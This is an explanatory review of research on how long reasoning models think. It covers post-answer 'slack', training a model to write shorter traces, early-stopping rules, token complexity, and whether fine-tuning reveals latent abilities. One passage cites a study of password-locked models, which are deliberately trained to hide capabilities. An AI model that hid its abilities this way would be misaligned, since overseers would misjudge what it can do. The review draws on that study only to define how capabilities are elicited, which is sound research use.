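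Suppose a trace has $T$ thinking tokens and final answer $a$, and the readouts are $r_1, \dots, r_k$. The answer settles at the smallest $j$ for which

$$r_j = r_{j+1} = \dots = r_k = a$$

and the slack is $T - 2048j$ tokens. If the last readout differs from the final answer, or the trace is too short for any readouts, the slack is zero. Here is an invented trace of 15,000 thinking tokens:

| Thinking tokens so far | 2,048 | 4,096 | 6,144 | 8,192 | 10,240 | 12,288 | 15,000 (end) |
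|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 12 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The answer settles at 10,240 tokens, which leaves 4,760 tokens of slack, or 32% of the trace. The three readouts of 18 don't count because the model later changed its answer. Slack is a stricter measure than the redundancy Zhai and colleagues reported, which helps explain their higher figures.

Slack isn't necessarily waste. If checking an answer finds an error in one trace out of ten, the checks in the other nine change nothing and count as slack, but the model couldn't have predicted which trace contained the error. Slack also doesn't measure whether the final answer is right.

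### How much of the thinking was slack

Lorup took readouts from both models on two sets of problems that had played no part in training. The hard set has 279 recent competition problems, 397 hard MATH problems and 600 questions from SuperGPQA, which covers graduate-level subjects. The confirmation set has 2,275 problems in mathematics, science, logic, general knowledge and code. With a 32K thinking budget, the average thinking tokens per trace were:

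| Set | Model | Before the answer settled | Slack | Slack as share of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Qwen3.5-9B | 7,379 | 8,677 | 54% |
| Hard | Concise-9B | 6,349 | 4,403 | 41% |
| Confirmation | Qwen3.5-9B | 3,880 | 6,849 | 64% |
| Confirmation | Concise-9B | 3,521 | 3,293 | 48% |

In half of Qwen3.5-9B's traces, the answer settled within the first 36% of the thinking. Traces that ended in a wrong answer also had 59% slack on both sets, so the model often settled on a mistake and kept thinking without correcting it.

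Over the two sets combined, Concise-9B wrote 4,414 fewer thinking tokens per trace than the base model. Slack fell by 51%, and the thinking before it by 12%. Slack made up 59% of the base model's thinking but 86% of the reduction, so training removed it disproportionately.

The 86% may be somewhat too high. Traces under about 3,000 tokens have no readouts and are counted as having no slack. Concise-9B had 822 such traces and the base model had 402, so some of Concise-9B's remaining slack is probably missing from the count. But on problems where both models finished and wrote at least 4,096 thinking tokens, the share was 93%, so the short traces don't seem to explain the result.

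The amount of slack may also depend on the cue's wording. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) tested two other models with two wordings of the cue at the same points in their traces. The answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Lorup used only one wording. Another could change some of the late readouts, and a single changed readout can move the point where the answer settles by thousands of tokens.

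Other estimates of how much reasoning could be cut vary widely. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) found that five reasoning models wrote 41% to 52% of their tokens after reaching their final answer. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (Liu and Wang, 2025) found much less to remove, with answers most often settling about 80% of the way through the reasoning on GSM8K and MATH-500, and about 90% on GPQA and AIME 2024. So the figures of 54% and 64% describe Qwen3.5-9B under one procedure and shouldn't be generalized to other long-thinking models.

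A model's answer can also be settled well before its trace states it. Lorup searched the base model's traces for explicit statements such as "the answer is" and found that only 8% of the thinking on the hard set and 10% on the confirmation set came after a stable statement of the final answer. Reading the traces would therefore miss most of the slack measured with the readouts.

### Accuracy at 32K and 80K tokens

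Lorup also tested both models on 5,432 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, which brought the total to 8,983 held-out problems. A 32K limit cuts off more of the base model's answers, so he then let every unfinished trace continue to 80K tokens. The last two columns show how many more or fewer problems Concise-9B solved than the base model:

| Set | Problems | Tokens, base | Tokens, Concise-9B | Accuracy at 32K, base | Accuracy at 32K, Concise-9B | Difference at 32K | Difference at 80K |
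|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1,276 | 16,900 | 11,700 | 73.2% | 72.9% | −4 | −25 |
| Competition problems in the hard set | 279 | 26,900 | 21,400 | 68.1% | 69.2% | +3 | −15 |
| Confirmation | 2,275 | 11,500 | 7,700 | 85.5% | 85.5% | 0 | −2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 5,432 | 10,300 | 6,600 | 82.9% | 82.6% | −14 | −12 |
| All | 8,983 | 11,600 | 7,600 | 82.2% | 82.0% | −18 | −39 |

At 32K, Concise-9B used 0.66 times as many tokens as the base model, and its accuracy was equivalent to within one point, meaning that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −1 and +1 points. This is stronger evidence of similar accuracy than the lack of a significant difference, which can result from a small test even when accuracy differs.

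The training also seems to have preserved solutions that the model finds only occasionally. On the 498 development problems, pass@4, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts, was 91.9% before training and 92.0% after, equivalent within a two-point margin. If training had shortened answers by limiting the model to one way of solving each problem, it might have removed some of these solutions without lowering average accuracy. However, average accuracy on the set's 198 hard science questions fell from 82.1% to 80.3%.

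Concise-9B's loss on hard problems becomes visible with 80K tokens. The base model gained 32 correct answers by continuing its 213 unfinished traces, and Concise-9B gained 11 by continuing its 93 unfinished traces. Concise-9B ended up 25 problems behind (95% interval 1 to 49), which is about 2% of the hard set. Its loss on the competition problems was larger, at over 5%.

Concise-9B seems to have stopped too early on some competition problems. Of the problems each model finished after 16K to 32K tokens of thinking, Concise-9B got 77% right and the base model 91%. Concise-9B ran out of budget on far fewer problems, so it probably gave wrong answers to some that the base model was still working on. A likely cause is the training data, which contained no traces longer than 8K tokens. But when Kaur and colleagues distilled an ordinary teacher under a tighter limit of 4,096 tokens, the student's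 accuracy rose slightly, so a short limit doesn't always lower accuracy.

Drawing more samples did not recover the loss. Lorup tested a procedure that draws two traces and accepts their answer if they agree, or draws two more and takes a majority vote if they don't. On the hard set, Concise-9B solved 20 fewer problems with this procedure than the base model. In a preregistered comparison on SuperGPQA, it solved seven fewer, and the result narrowly missed both the accuracy margin and the token limit he had set.

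### Whether the model only learned to stop earlier

Training on short answers might only make Concise-9B stop sooner, without changing how it reasons. If so, its accuracy should match that of the base model stopped at the same lengths.

Lorup tested this on the hard set. For each problem, he noted the length at which Concise-9B stopped and took the base model's readout at that length, or the base model's final answer if it had already finished. Measured this way, the base model got 866 problems right and Concise-9B got 930.

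Some of this gap would be expected anyway, because a model's answer is more reliable when it finishes reasoning on its own than when it is forced to answer partway through. To estimate how much, Lorup repeated the calculation with three more sets of base-model traces in place of Concise-9B's. In these sets, the base model solved 9, 17 and 32 more problems than predicted. Concise-9B therefore solved about 45 more problems than would be expected from additional base-model samples, with a 95% interval of 17 to 73.

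This is good evidence that the trained model reaches some answers faster, but 45 may be an overestimate. Another base-model trace is about as long as the original on average, so the original has often finished by that length and needs no forced answer. Concise-9B stops earlier, so more of the answers in its comparison are forced, and the adjustment probably doesn't correct for this enough.

The results at intermediate budgets show the same pattern. On the hard set, Concise-9B solved 27 more problems than the base model with 8K tokens and 28 more with 12K. The base model caught up at 32K and was ahead at 80K. Training thus made the model better at short budgets and somewhat worse at very long ones.

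### The Olmo replication and the spread in length

Lorup developed the recipe on the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, where it cut tokens by 43% with no significant loss of accuracy on the development problems. He then applied it unchanged to Olmo-3-7B-Think, from a different developer. This model had learned its long reasoning through fine-tuning on reasoning data, then preference training, then reinforcement learning with checkable answers (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Lorup's training hardly changed its accuracy but made its answers only 1% to 4% shorter.

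Lorup attributes this to how much the model's own answer lengths vary. Selection can only choose among samples the model already writes, so if they are all of similar length, choosing the shortest changes little. He notes that Olmo was already terse, at 9,800 tokens per trace on the development problems, compared with 16,000 for Qwen3.5-9B and 18,200 for Qwen3.5-4B.

However, these are average lengths, and answers can be short on average but still vary a lot in length. Lorup doesn't report how much any model's correct answers to the same question varied in length, although he had eight traces per development problem from Qwen3.5-9B and could have calculated it. He and colleagues calculated it for Qwen3-4B, and the same measure would work here.

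A rough calculation suggests that a narrow spread can't be the full explanation. Suppose all four samples are correct, their lengths follow a normal distribution, and $s$ is the standard deviation as a share of the mean. The two shortest samples are then on average $0.66s$ below the mean. If the model fully adopted the length of its training examples in both rounds, its new length as a share of the old one would be

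$$(1 - 0.66s)^2$$

The standard deviation would have to be about 28% of the mean to produce Concise-9B's 0.66, slightly above the 17% to 26% implied by the results from Hassid and colleagues. The 8K budget may account for the difference by removing long samples. The standard deviation would have to be only about 2% of the mean to explain Olmo's 0.97 on the development problems. None of the 13 models in *CASTILLO* averaged below 7%, although these were on different tasks.

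More likely, Olmo's lengths varied by more than that, and the training failed to pass on most of the difference. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, QwQ's shortest correct answers were 27% shorter than its greedy ones, yet fine-tuning on them shortened its answers by only 2%. Preference training with the same answers shortened them by 22%, so QwQ could have become briefer than ordinary fine-tuning made it. Deng and colleagues likewise got almost no reduction from training three long-thinking models on the models' own shortest ordinary samples. The spread in lengths limits how much selecting short answers can help, and a model may learn only part of the available reduction.

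The two Qwen3.5 models are therefore the unusual cases. Olmo had the same two rounds and the same 8K budget, so these can't be sufficient on their own. Lorup had tuned the recipe on a Qwen3.5 model, and the training settings may suit that family better. He ran each training round only once, so we also don't know how much the saving would vary between runs.

### Stopping rules at inference

While a model is still writing, nobody knows whether its current answer will last. This makes it hard to cut slack by stopping a trace once its answer has settled, although that seems simpler than training the model to write less. If that point were known in advance, stopping each of Qwen3.5-9B's traces there would keep every answer and use only 44% of the tokens on the hard set and 35% on the confirmation set.

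Liu and Wang proposed stopping once the model has given the same answer several times in a row. Lorup tried this with his readouts, which are further apart than the sentence-by-sentence checks that they used:

| Set | Rule | Tokens relative to full trace | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | three readouts agree | 0.45 | −9.2 points |
| Hard | two readouts agree | 0.30 | −13.7 points |
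| Confirmation | three readouts agree | 0.56 | −2.4 points |
| Confirmation | two readouts agree | 0.40 | −4.5 points |

In the invented trace, the readouts give 18 three times in a row, so the rule stops too early, at 8,192 tokens, when the model would soon have changed its answer to 24.

Requiring more agreement doesn't solve this. Mo and colleagues tested 3,520 versions of the rule on Qwen3-8B and a distilled 7B model, varying how many answers had to agree, how often they checked and how early the rule could stop a trace. They decided beforehand that a useful rule must save at least 10% of the tokens while losing at most one point of accuracy, or save more under one of two looser accuracy limits. No version met any of these standards. With every benchmark weighted equally, the rules that lost at most one point saved no more than 0.2%. That figure depends heavily on the weighting, because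 one benchmark had only six problems in this test and another had only eight. With every problem weighted equally, the best such rule saved 9.1%, still below the required 10%.

When stopping early changed the final answer, it usually prevented a correction. One version, which required 12 answers to agree before stopping, saved 32% of the tokens. In 216 cases, it stopped with an answer that the full trace later changed. The model would have corrected a mistake in 155 of these cases, abandoned a right answer in 16, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 45. Some imbalance is unavoidable when most full traces end correctly, but these cases show that answers often agree repeatedly before the reasoning is finished.

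Part of the problem is that a forced readout makes the model give an answer even when it hasn't settled on one. Mo and colleagues had two people label 134 wrong stops from a separate test. In 57% of them, the model hadn't yet settled on an answer and gave a guess or an intermediate result. It had settled on a wrong answer in only 25%. A guess or intermediate result can repeat many times and look like a conclusion.

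Agreement is more informative once a trace has ended. Lorup accepted a finished trace's final answer if it matched the trace's last two readouts, and otherwise drew more samples. On the confirmation set, this rule gave Concise-9B almost the same accuracy as always drawing at least two traces, with 0.67 times the tokens.

Other signals work better while the model is still reasoning. The DEER method prompts the model for a trial answer at natural breaks in its reasoning and stops if the model gives that answer a high enough probability. In tests by Mo and colleagues, DEER saved 28% of the tokens and lost only 0.3 points. Min and colleagues had less success with it, partly because the trial answers use tokens. On science questions, it made one model use about four times as many tokens as the full trace. Their own method, PUMA, detects steps that repeat earlier ones and prompts for trial answers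 mainly at those points. It saved 26% of the tokens on average across five models and maintained their accuracy.

So stopping rules don't always lose accuracy, but rules based only on agreement do, and training has an advantage over them. These rules use only the series of answers and leave the reasoning unchanged. Training changes the reasoning, which is how Concise-9B could be right more often than the base model at the same length. Its training examples were also complete traces that the model had ended on its own with a correct answer, so none of them broke off before a correction. Whether the trained model stops can also depend on everything it has computed so far, including its confidence, which DEER's results suggest is useful.

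Min and colleagues found some direct evidence that the choice of stopping points matters in training too. They fine-tuned R1-Distill-7B on traces cut either at PUMA's stopping points or at points from a fixed grid, then tested both resulting models without any stopping rule. The original model averaged 63.0% across MATH-500, AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond. Training on PUMA's cuts raised the average to 66.9% with 19% fewer tokens, while training on the fixed-grid cuts lowered it to 54.1% with 28% fewer.

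## How few written steps a problem needs

Concise-9B fell behind on the longest competition problems, so a model presumably starts to fail when its reasoning is shorter than some minimum length. Lee, Che and Peng (2025) tried to measure that length for individual questions in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* They concluded that each question needs a minimum number of tokens, and that ordinary prompts produce several times as many. Measurements from 2026 suggest that the minimum is sometimes close to zero, which makes it harder to treat a short correct answer as an example of short correct reasoning.

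### Thirty-one ways to ask for brevity

Lee and colleagues gave five chat models 500 questions each from GSM8K, MATH and the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, and asked every question with 31 different prompts. Some prompts set a limit on words, letters, tokens or steps. Others asked for bullet points, for Chinese, or for text without spaces or proper grammar. The table shows accuracy and average tokens on the MMLU-Pro questions for seven of the prompts:

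| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 42%, 10 | 48%, 8 | 43%, 20 |
| Think step by step | 81%, 586 | 81%, 324 | 74%, 552 |
| Be concise | 80%, 415 | 78%, 227 | 77%, 443 |
| No proper grammar | 79%, 189 | 77%, 173 | 68%, 217 |
| Only numbers or equations | 79%, 222 | 77%, 130 | 63%, 304 |
| Bullet points | 75%, 185 | 76%, 167 | 70%, 194 |
| Abbreviate words | 74%, 275 | 77%, 220 | 70%, 327 |

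GPT-4o could use two thirds fewer tokens and lose only two points of accuracy. When the researchers plotted accuracy against length, almost all the prompts for a given model fell on one curve. They concluded that the length of the reasoning matters far more than its form.

Response length predicts accuracy only approximately. GPT-4o used more tokens with abbreviated words than with bad grammar, yet it was less accurate. Unusual spellings probably split into more tokens, which would add length without adding reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B was also less accurate with 304 tokens of numbers and equations than with 194 tokens of bullet points.

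### Token complexity

The shared curve could arise if every question had its own minimum response length. Lee and colleagues propose that a model answers question $i$ correctly if and only if its response has at least $\tau_i$ tokens, whatever the prompt. They call $\tau_i$ the question's token complexity for that model.

To estimate it, they take the 31 responses to a question and try each observed length as the threshold. Let $t_{i,k}$ be the length of response $k$, and let $a_{i,k}$ be 1 if that response is correct and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the threshold that classifies the most responses correctly:

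$$\hat\tau_i = \arg\max_{t}\ \frac{1}{31}\sum_{k=1}^{31} \mathbf{1}\big\{a_{i,k} = \mathbf{1}\{t_{i,k} \ge t\}\big\}$$

The threshold is infinite if predicting failure at every length is most accurate. For one MATH-500 question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's threshold was about 53 tokens, which correctly predicted success or failure for all but two of the 31 prompts.

On average, the thresholds classified 90% to 97% of the responses correctly, but this is weaker support than it looks. A very low threshold predicts success for every prompt, so if the model answers a question correctly with 28 of the 31 prompts, the score is at least 90% even if length has no effect. The researchers also scored the thresholds on the same responses they had used to choose them. A stricter test would be to estimate the thresholds from some prompts and predict the results of the others.

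Thresholds differ between models as well as between questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 97% and 95% of the GSM8K questions correctly, but their average thresholds were 18 and 42 tokens.

### The best possible saving

If thresholds exist, a model saves the most tokens by writing exactly as many as each problem needs. Suppose five problems have thresholds of 20, 50, 80, 150 and 400 tokens. A uniform budget gives each problem the same number of tokens. An adaptive budget has the same total but allocates tokens to the problems with the lowest thresholds first.

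| Average tokens per problem | Accuracy, uniform budget | Accuracy, adaptive budget |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20% | 60% |
| 60 | 40% | 80% |
| 140 | 60% | 100% |
| 400 | 100% | 100% |

With 60 tokens for each of the five problems, the model solves only the first two. If it can divide the same 300 tokens freely, it solves the first four, using all 300. Solving all five takes an average of 140 tokens per problem with an adaptive budget (the mean of the thresholds) and 400 per problem with a uniform one.

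Lee and colleagues calculated this minimum for each model and benchmark. Asking the models to be concise shortened their answers by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, while the ideal allocation would shorten them by a factor of 2.6 to 11.2. On GSM8K, GPT-4o averaged 266 tokens when thinking step by step and 190 when asked to be concise, but the calculated minimum was 24.

As the researchers acknowledge, no real prompt is likely to reach that minimum, because doing so would require knowing every threshold in advance. The calculation also assigns zero tokens to problems the model never solves. If the fifth problem in the example were unsolvable at any length, the minimum would fall from 140 tokens to 60, although the model still couldn't detect that the problem was unsolvable before it started writing.

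Much of the saving comes from having an answer key. The researchers first asked for a bare answer and used a longer prompt only if that answer was wrong. For GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, bare answers take 10 tokens and are right 42% of the time. If each of the remaining 58% of questions took another 189 tokens, the average would be about 120, close to the calculated minimum of 121. The real average would be somewhat higher, since the remaining questions are harder and tend to take more tokens.

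Without a key, the models were poor at judging how much to write. When GPT-4o first estimated how many tokens it needed, its results fell slightly below the shared curve. Its answer lengths had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the thresholds, compared with 0.54 when the prompt only asked for bad grammar. So GPT-4o already wrote more on harder questions, and asking it to plan its length did not improve the match.

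### Skipping the thinking block

A long-thinking model normally writes a thinking block, then a solution that sets out the steps again. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) filled the block themselves with a sentence stating that the thinking was finished. R1-Distill-32B then went straight to the solution.

With a limit of 700 tokens, the model solved 51.3% of the problems from the AMC 2023 mathematics competition when it skipped the thinking block, compared with 28.9% when it used it. A limit this tight favours skipping because it often interrupts the thinking and forces an early answer. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking gave better accuracy on a single attempt.

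With no token limit, skipping the thinking block worked as well as thinking on two benchmarks of formal proofs, while using 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On the other benchmarks, it was less accurate with a single attempt, but its pass@k caught up at the largest k. The model could therefore solve many of these problems without the thinking block, but less reliably. If it solves a problem in 30% of attempts, it has a 94% chance of getting at least one correct answer in eight attempts. Repeated attempts help most when a program can identify the correct answer, as it can with formal proofs.

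When a model skips the thinking block, its solution still contains written reasoning, and on a programming benchmark, skipping the block barely reduced the number of tokens. *AdaptThink* (2025) left the block empty instead of filling it with a sentence, and found that thinking helped notably only on challenging problems. It then trained models to choose whether to think based on the problem's difficulty.

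### Answers with no written reasoning

More recent models can solve quite difficult problems without writing anything before the answer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, from September 2026, covers an OpenAI model running with zero reasoning tokens ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). Its accuracy on some of the short-answer benchmarks was:

| Benchmark | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GSM1k, grade-school word problems | 97% |
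| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 89% |
| Chess puzzles | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 77% |
| Sudoku | 31% |
| KenKen, a number-grid puzzle | 15% |

The researchers also estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. They guess 15 to 40 minutes, but this depends heavily on ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks, on which they assumed the model would score zero. Fitting only the real short-answer benchmarks gave 2.5 hours, with no useful upper limit. The individual scores are more informative and show that the amount of writing a problem needs depends greatly on its type.

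Extra tokens can help a model even when they carry no information about the problem. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by 12 points, presumably by giving the model more computation. Gains on the other benchmarks were smaller or absent.

Rohan Subramani tested longer chains of facts in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without ...* (2026). In one prompt, the model had to work out which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts. When the prompt described Belgrade only as the capital farthest down the Danube, accuracy fell to 70%. When Astra also had to identify the Danube from Albert Einstein's birthplace, accuracy fell to 20%.

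Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five such steps, compared with two or three for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. He wrote only 24 prompts, and a model may sometimes find the answer without taking every step. Still, the decline as the chain gets longer suggests that Astra works through some of the steps internally and needs to write when there are too many.

### Why the best length might be intermediate

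A token threshold sets a lower limit on length but no upper one. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, argue that accuracy also falls when a model writes too many steps. In their theory, a problem consists of $T$ additions, which the model divides equally among $N$ steps. At each step, it sets up the wrong sum with probability $\sigma$. It also miscalculates with a probability proportional to the number of additions in that step, and inversely proportional to its capability $M$. Leaving out a constant factor, the chance of a correct final answer is

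$$A(N) = \left[(1-\sigma)\left(1-\frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^N$$

With few steps, each calculation is hard. With many, there are more chances to set one up wrongly. For 24 additions and a 3% setup error, the formula gives:

| Steps | Weaker model, M = 40 | Stronger model, M = 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 78% |
| 2 | 46% | 76% |
| 3 | 47% | 74% |
| 6 | 44% | 68% |
| 24 | 26% | 39% |

The weaker model does best with three steps and the stronger one with a single step. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that, under these assumptions, the best number of steps rises with the problem's difficulty and falls with the model's capability.

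The same pattern appeared in the Qwen2.5 chat models. In a sample of 60 solutions of varied length to each of 30 hard MATH problems per model, the most accurate length was 14 steps for the 1.5B model and 4 for the 72B model. The peaks are probably somewhat exaggerated, because 60 solutions spread over many lengths leave few at each, so one length can look best by luck.

The researchers also trained a small GPT-2 model on addition problems, using solutions of five different lengths in equal numbers. On problems with 24 additions, the model was right 96% of the time with five steps and 68% with 24. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers then shifted it toward five-step solutions. So a model that can already write solutions of several lengths can settle on a short one without a reward for brevity, if the short one is more accurate.

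The formula assumes that one wrong step ruins the answer. Long-thinking models can notice and repair errors, so extra steps don't have to reduce their accuracy. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* also found that the most common answer across a model's samples kept getting more accurate with length, even where the accuracy of single samples levelled off or declined. At those lengths, the model's answers vary more from sample to sample.

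### Minimal traces and invalid ones

Training data can lead a model to write traces with no unnecessary steps even when it hasn't worked out what the problem needs. In September 2026, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues tested this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* on synthetic grade-school problems, where a program can check every step. In one problem, the model must find how many organs a salt marsh has from facts about its manatees and their organs. The problem also mentions walruses in an estuary, which are irrelevant.

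GPT-2-sized models, with 124 million parameters, were trained on problems that need up to 15 operations. On problems with 15 operations, a model trained only on minimal traces wrote minimal traces 99.9% of the time. A model trained on traces that calculate every quantity wrote them only 40.2% of the time. Because 37.8% of the problems contained no unnecessary quantities, this means the second model almost never wrote a minimal trace when there was something to leave out.

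A third model was trained on examples of which 10% had minimal traces, and 73.9% of the traces it wrote were minimal. If it always wrote a minimal trace when the problem contained nothing unnecessary, it must also have done so on about 58% of the other problems. Greedy decoding may explain why a style that was rare in training became the usual one, because the longer traces used random orders, which spread their probability over many different texts.

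The researchers then kept the text of a problem but asked about a different quantity. Among correct answers to problems generated with 20 operations, the share of traces with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in problems with more irrelevant facts. Most of the extra steps were part of solving the original question. Over 90% of the correct traces still had no unnecessary steps, so Puduppully and colleagues' conclusion that minimality fails here is too strong. But the model did partly follow a habit of calculating toward the kind of quantity that problems usually ask for.

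Correct answers also came with invalid traces, increasingly often as problems got longer than those in training. These are the results for the model trained only on valid, minimal traces:

| Operations needed | Accuracy | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, 750 of the 2,376 correct answers had invalid traces. In nearly half of these, a program could detect the error from the trace alone, mostly because it couldn't parse the text. The other 384, about 16% of all correct answers at this level, looked sound but failed when the program compared them with the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity.

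Some invalid traces reached the right answer by chance, because the problems use arithmetic modulo 23 and so have only 23 possible answers. Always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time. But roughly 30% of the invalid traces at this level led to the right answer, so many of them probably contained useful work.

Another experiment supports that interpretation. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces in which they had scrambled the words of the first 30% of sentences. None of the model's own traces was valid, yet it solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model trained to write no trace. The experiment used only tiny models and synthetic problems, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to commercial systems.

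### What a short correct answer is evidence of

A short correct answer may come from a guess or from internal calculation, so training on such answers can make a model omit steps more often without improving its written reasoning. Testing the same model with no written reasoning roughly shows how much the short text contributes.

GPT-4o answered 42% of the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions correctly when it gave only an answer, and 79% when it first wrote a terse, ungrammatical trace of 189 tokens. So at least about half of its correct answers with the trace were to questions it got wrong without one. The trace probably helped on those questions, but it may have been unnecessary for the rest.

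This comparison becomes less useful as models improve. Astra solves 97% of grade-school problems without writing any steps, so a three-line solution to a GSM8K problem would be very weak evidence that it can reason concisely in writing. Harder problems are a better test, because models usually get them wrong when they write only the answer.

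## Whether fine-tuning surfaces an ability or teaches one

When a fine-tuned model solves a hard problem in a few sound lines where it used to write pages, training may have brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. Munkhbat and colleagues call the ability latent, which assumes the model already had it. Whether that is right depends on what "latent" means and on how thoroughly anyone searched the original model's answers for short solutions.

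### What "latent" can mean

In the weakest sense, every short solution is latent in every model. A language model gives each token in its vocabulary some probability at every step, so any text at all has a probability above zero. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that even picking tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. Mere possibility therefore proves nothing. There are three stronger claims that experiments can test:

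- Short correct solutions turn up within a stated number of samples under the ordinary prompt.
- They turn up under a different prompt, without any training.
- They turn up only after training.

A claim about what appears in a model's ordinary samples should include the number of samples drawn. If 1% of a model's answers to a question are short and correct, it takes 299 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At 0.1%, it takes 2,995. If 1,024 samples contain none, the rate is probably below 0.3%, but not necessarily zero.

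The rate has to cover every short correct solution, not one particular text. Take a solution of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90% given the ones before it. The probability of that exact text is

$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.00003$$

or about 1 in 38,000. But many of the alternative tokens only change the wording, and the model can still finish with a different short solution. The probability of the whole class depends on how many of the alternatives are harmless in this way:

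| Share of alternatives that keep the solution short and correct | Chance of staying on track, per token | Probability of some short correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.003% |
| Half | 95% | 0.6% |
| Nine tenths | 99% | 37% |

With 16 samples, a researcher would find a short solution about 9% of the time in the second case and almost always in the third, even though the exact text is equally unlikely in all three cases.

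*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it, which is useful for claims about other prompts. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For translating French words, a prompt asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a French dictionary isn't.

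By this standard, a prompt can reasonably include an instruction to be concise but not a worked solution to the question. Worked examples of other problems fall in between, because they may show a method as well as a style. The second question "1+1=?", which nearly halved the reasoning of two long-thinking models, easily meets the standard because it contains no information about how to solve the first question or how to be brief.

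When a solution appears only after training, the training may have amplified an ability too rare to show up in the original model's samples, or it may have taught the model a new one.

### Self-improvement as sharpening

A model that trains on its own output, with no outside feedback, can't gain information it didn't already contain, yet such training often improves models. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain this by noting that models are often better at judging answers than at producing them, so a model can hold "hidden knowledge" that ordinary sampling seldom reaches. They use "sharpening" to mean any process that moves probability toward the answers the model itself scores highest.

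One of their methods samples N answers, keeps the one with the highest score and fine-tunes on it. Munkhbat and colleagues use the same procedure with a different selection rule. The simplest score is the log-probability of the whole answer under the original model. Every extra token lowers this score, so it tends to favour short answers even though it doesn't explicitly reward brevity. If each token has a probability of 90%, a 100-token answer scores −10.5 and a 200-token answer scores −21.1.

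The theory also gives a price for extracting hidden knowledge. It depends on how often the model already produces its highest-scoring answer $y^\star(x)$ to a question $x$:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^\star(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

If that answer has a probability of 10% on half of the questions and 1% on the other half, $C$ is (10 + 100) / 2, or 55. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to $C$, so an ability that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many samples to bring out. Long answers make $C$ enormous if only one exact text counts, so they also analyse a looser version that accepts nearly optimal answers. Under additional assumptions, methods that explore unusual answers can succeed without this kind of coverage.

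In experiments across seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 answers often beat greedy decoding. Fine-tuning on answers chosen this way preserved a significant part of the gain in the combinations tested.

Sharpening only partly fits the hypothesis of latent concise reasoning, because Munkhbat and colleagues used an answer key to discard wrong answers. If a model is right once in 16 attempts and can't identify the correct one, the key adds information the model lacked. The argument that training can't add new information applies better to CRISP and to the comparison of light and heavy instructions, since neither used correct answers in self-distillation.

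### The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis

Munkhbat and colleagues also appeal to an older idea about fine-tuning. According to *LIMA* (2023), models learn almost all their knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training teaches them "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training. To test this, the researchers collected 1,000 prompts on varied subjects, with responses in a consistent style. A model that becomes concise after a few minutes of training on its own answers looks like another case of later training teaching a model which format to use.

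The difficulty is that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" have no precise definitions here. Some critics took the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model to its best possible performance, and showed that they often don't. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the vague terms with a quantity. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, they define

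$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the score when it has access to the model. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or parameter changes, all compressed. Adaptation is superficial to the extent that a short program is enough for a task that would need a very long one without the model.

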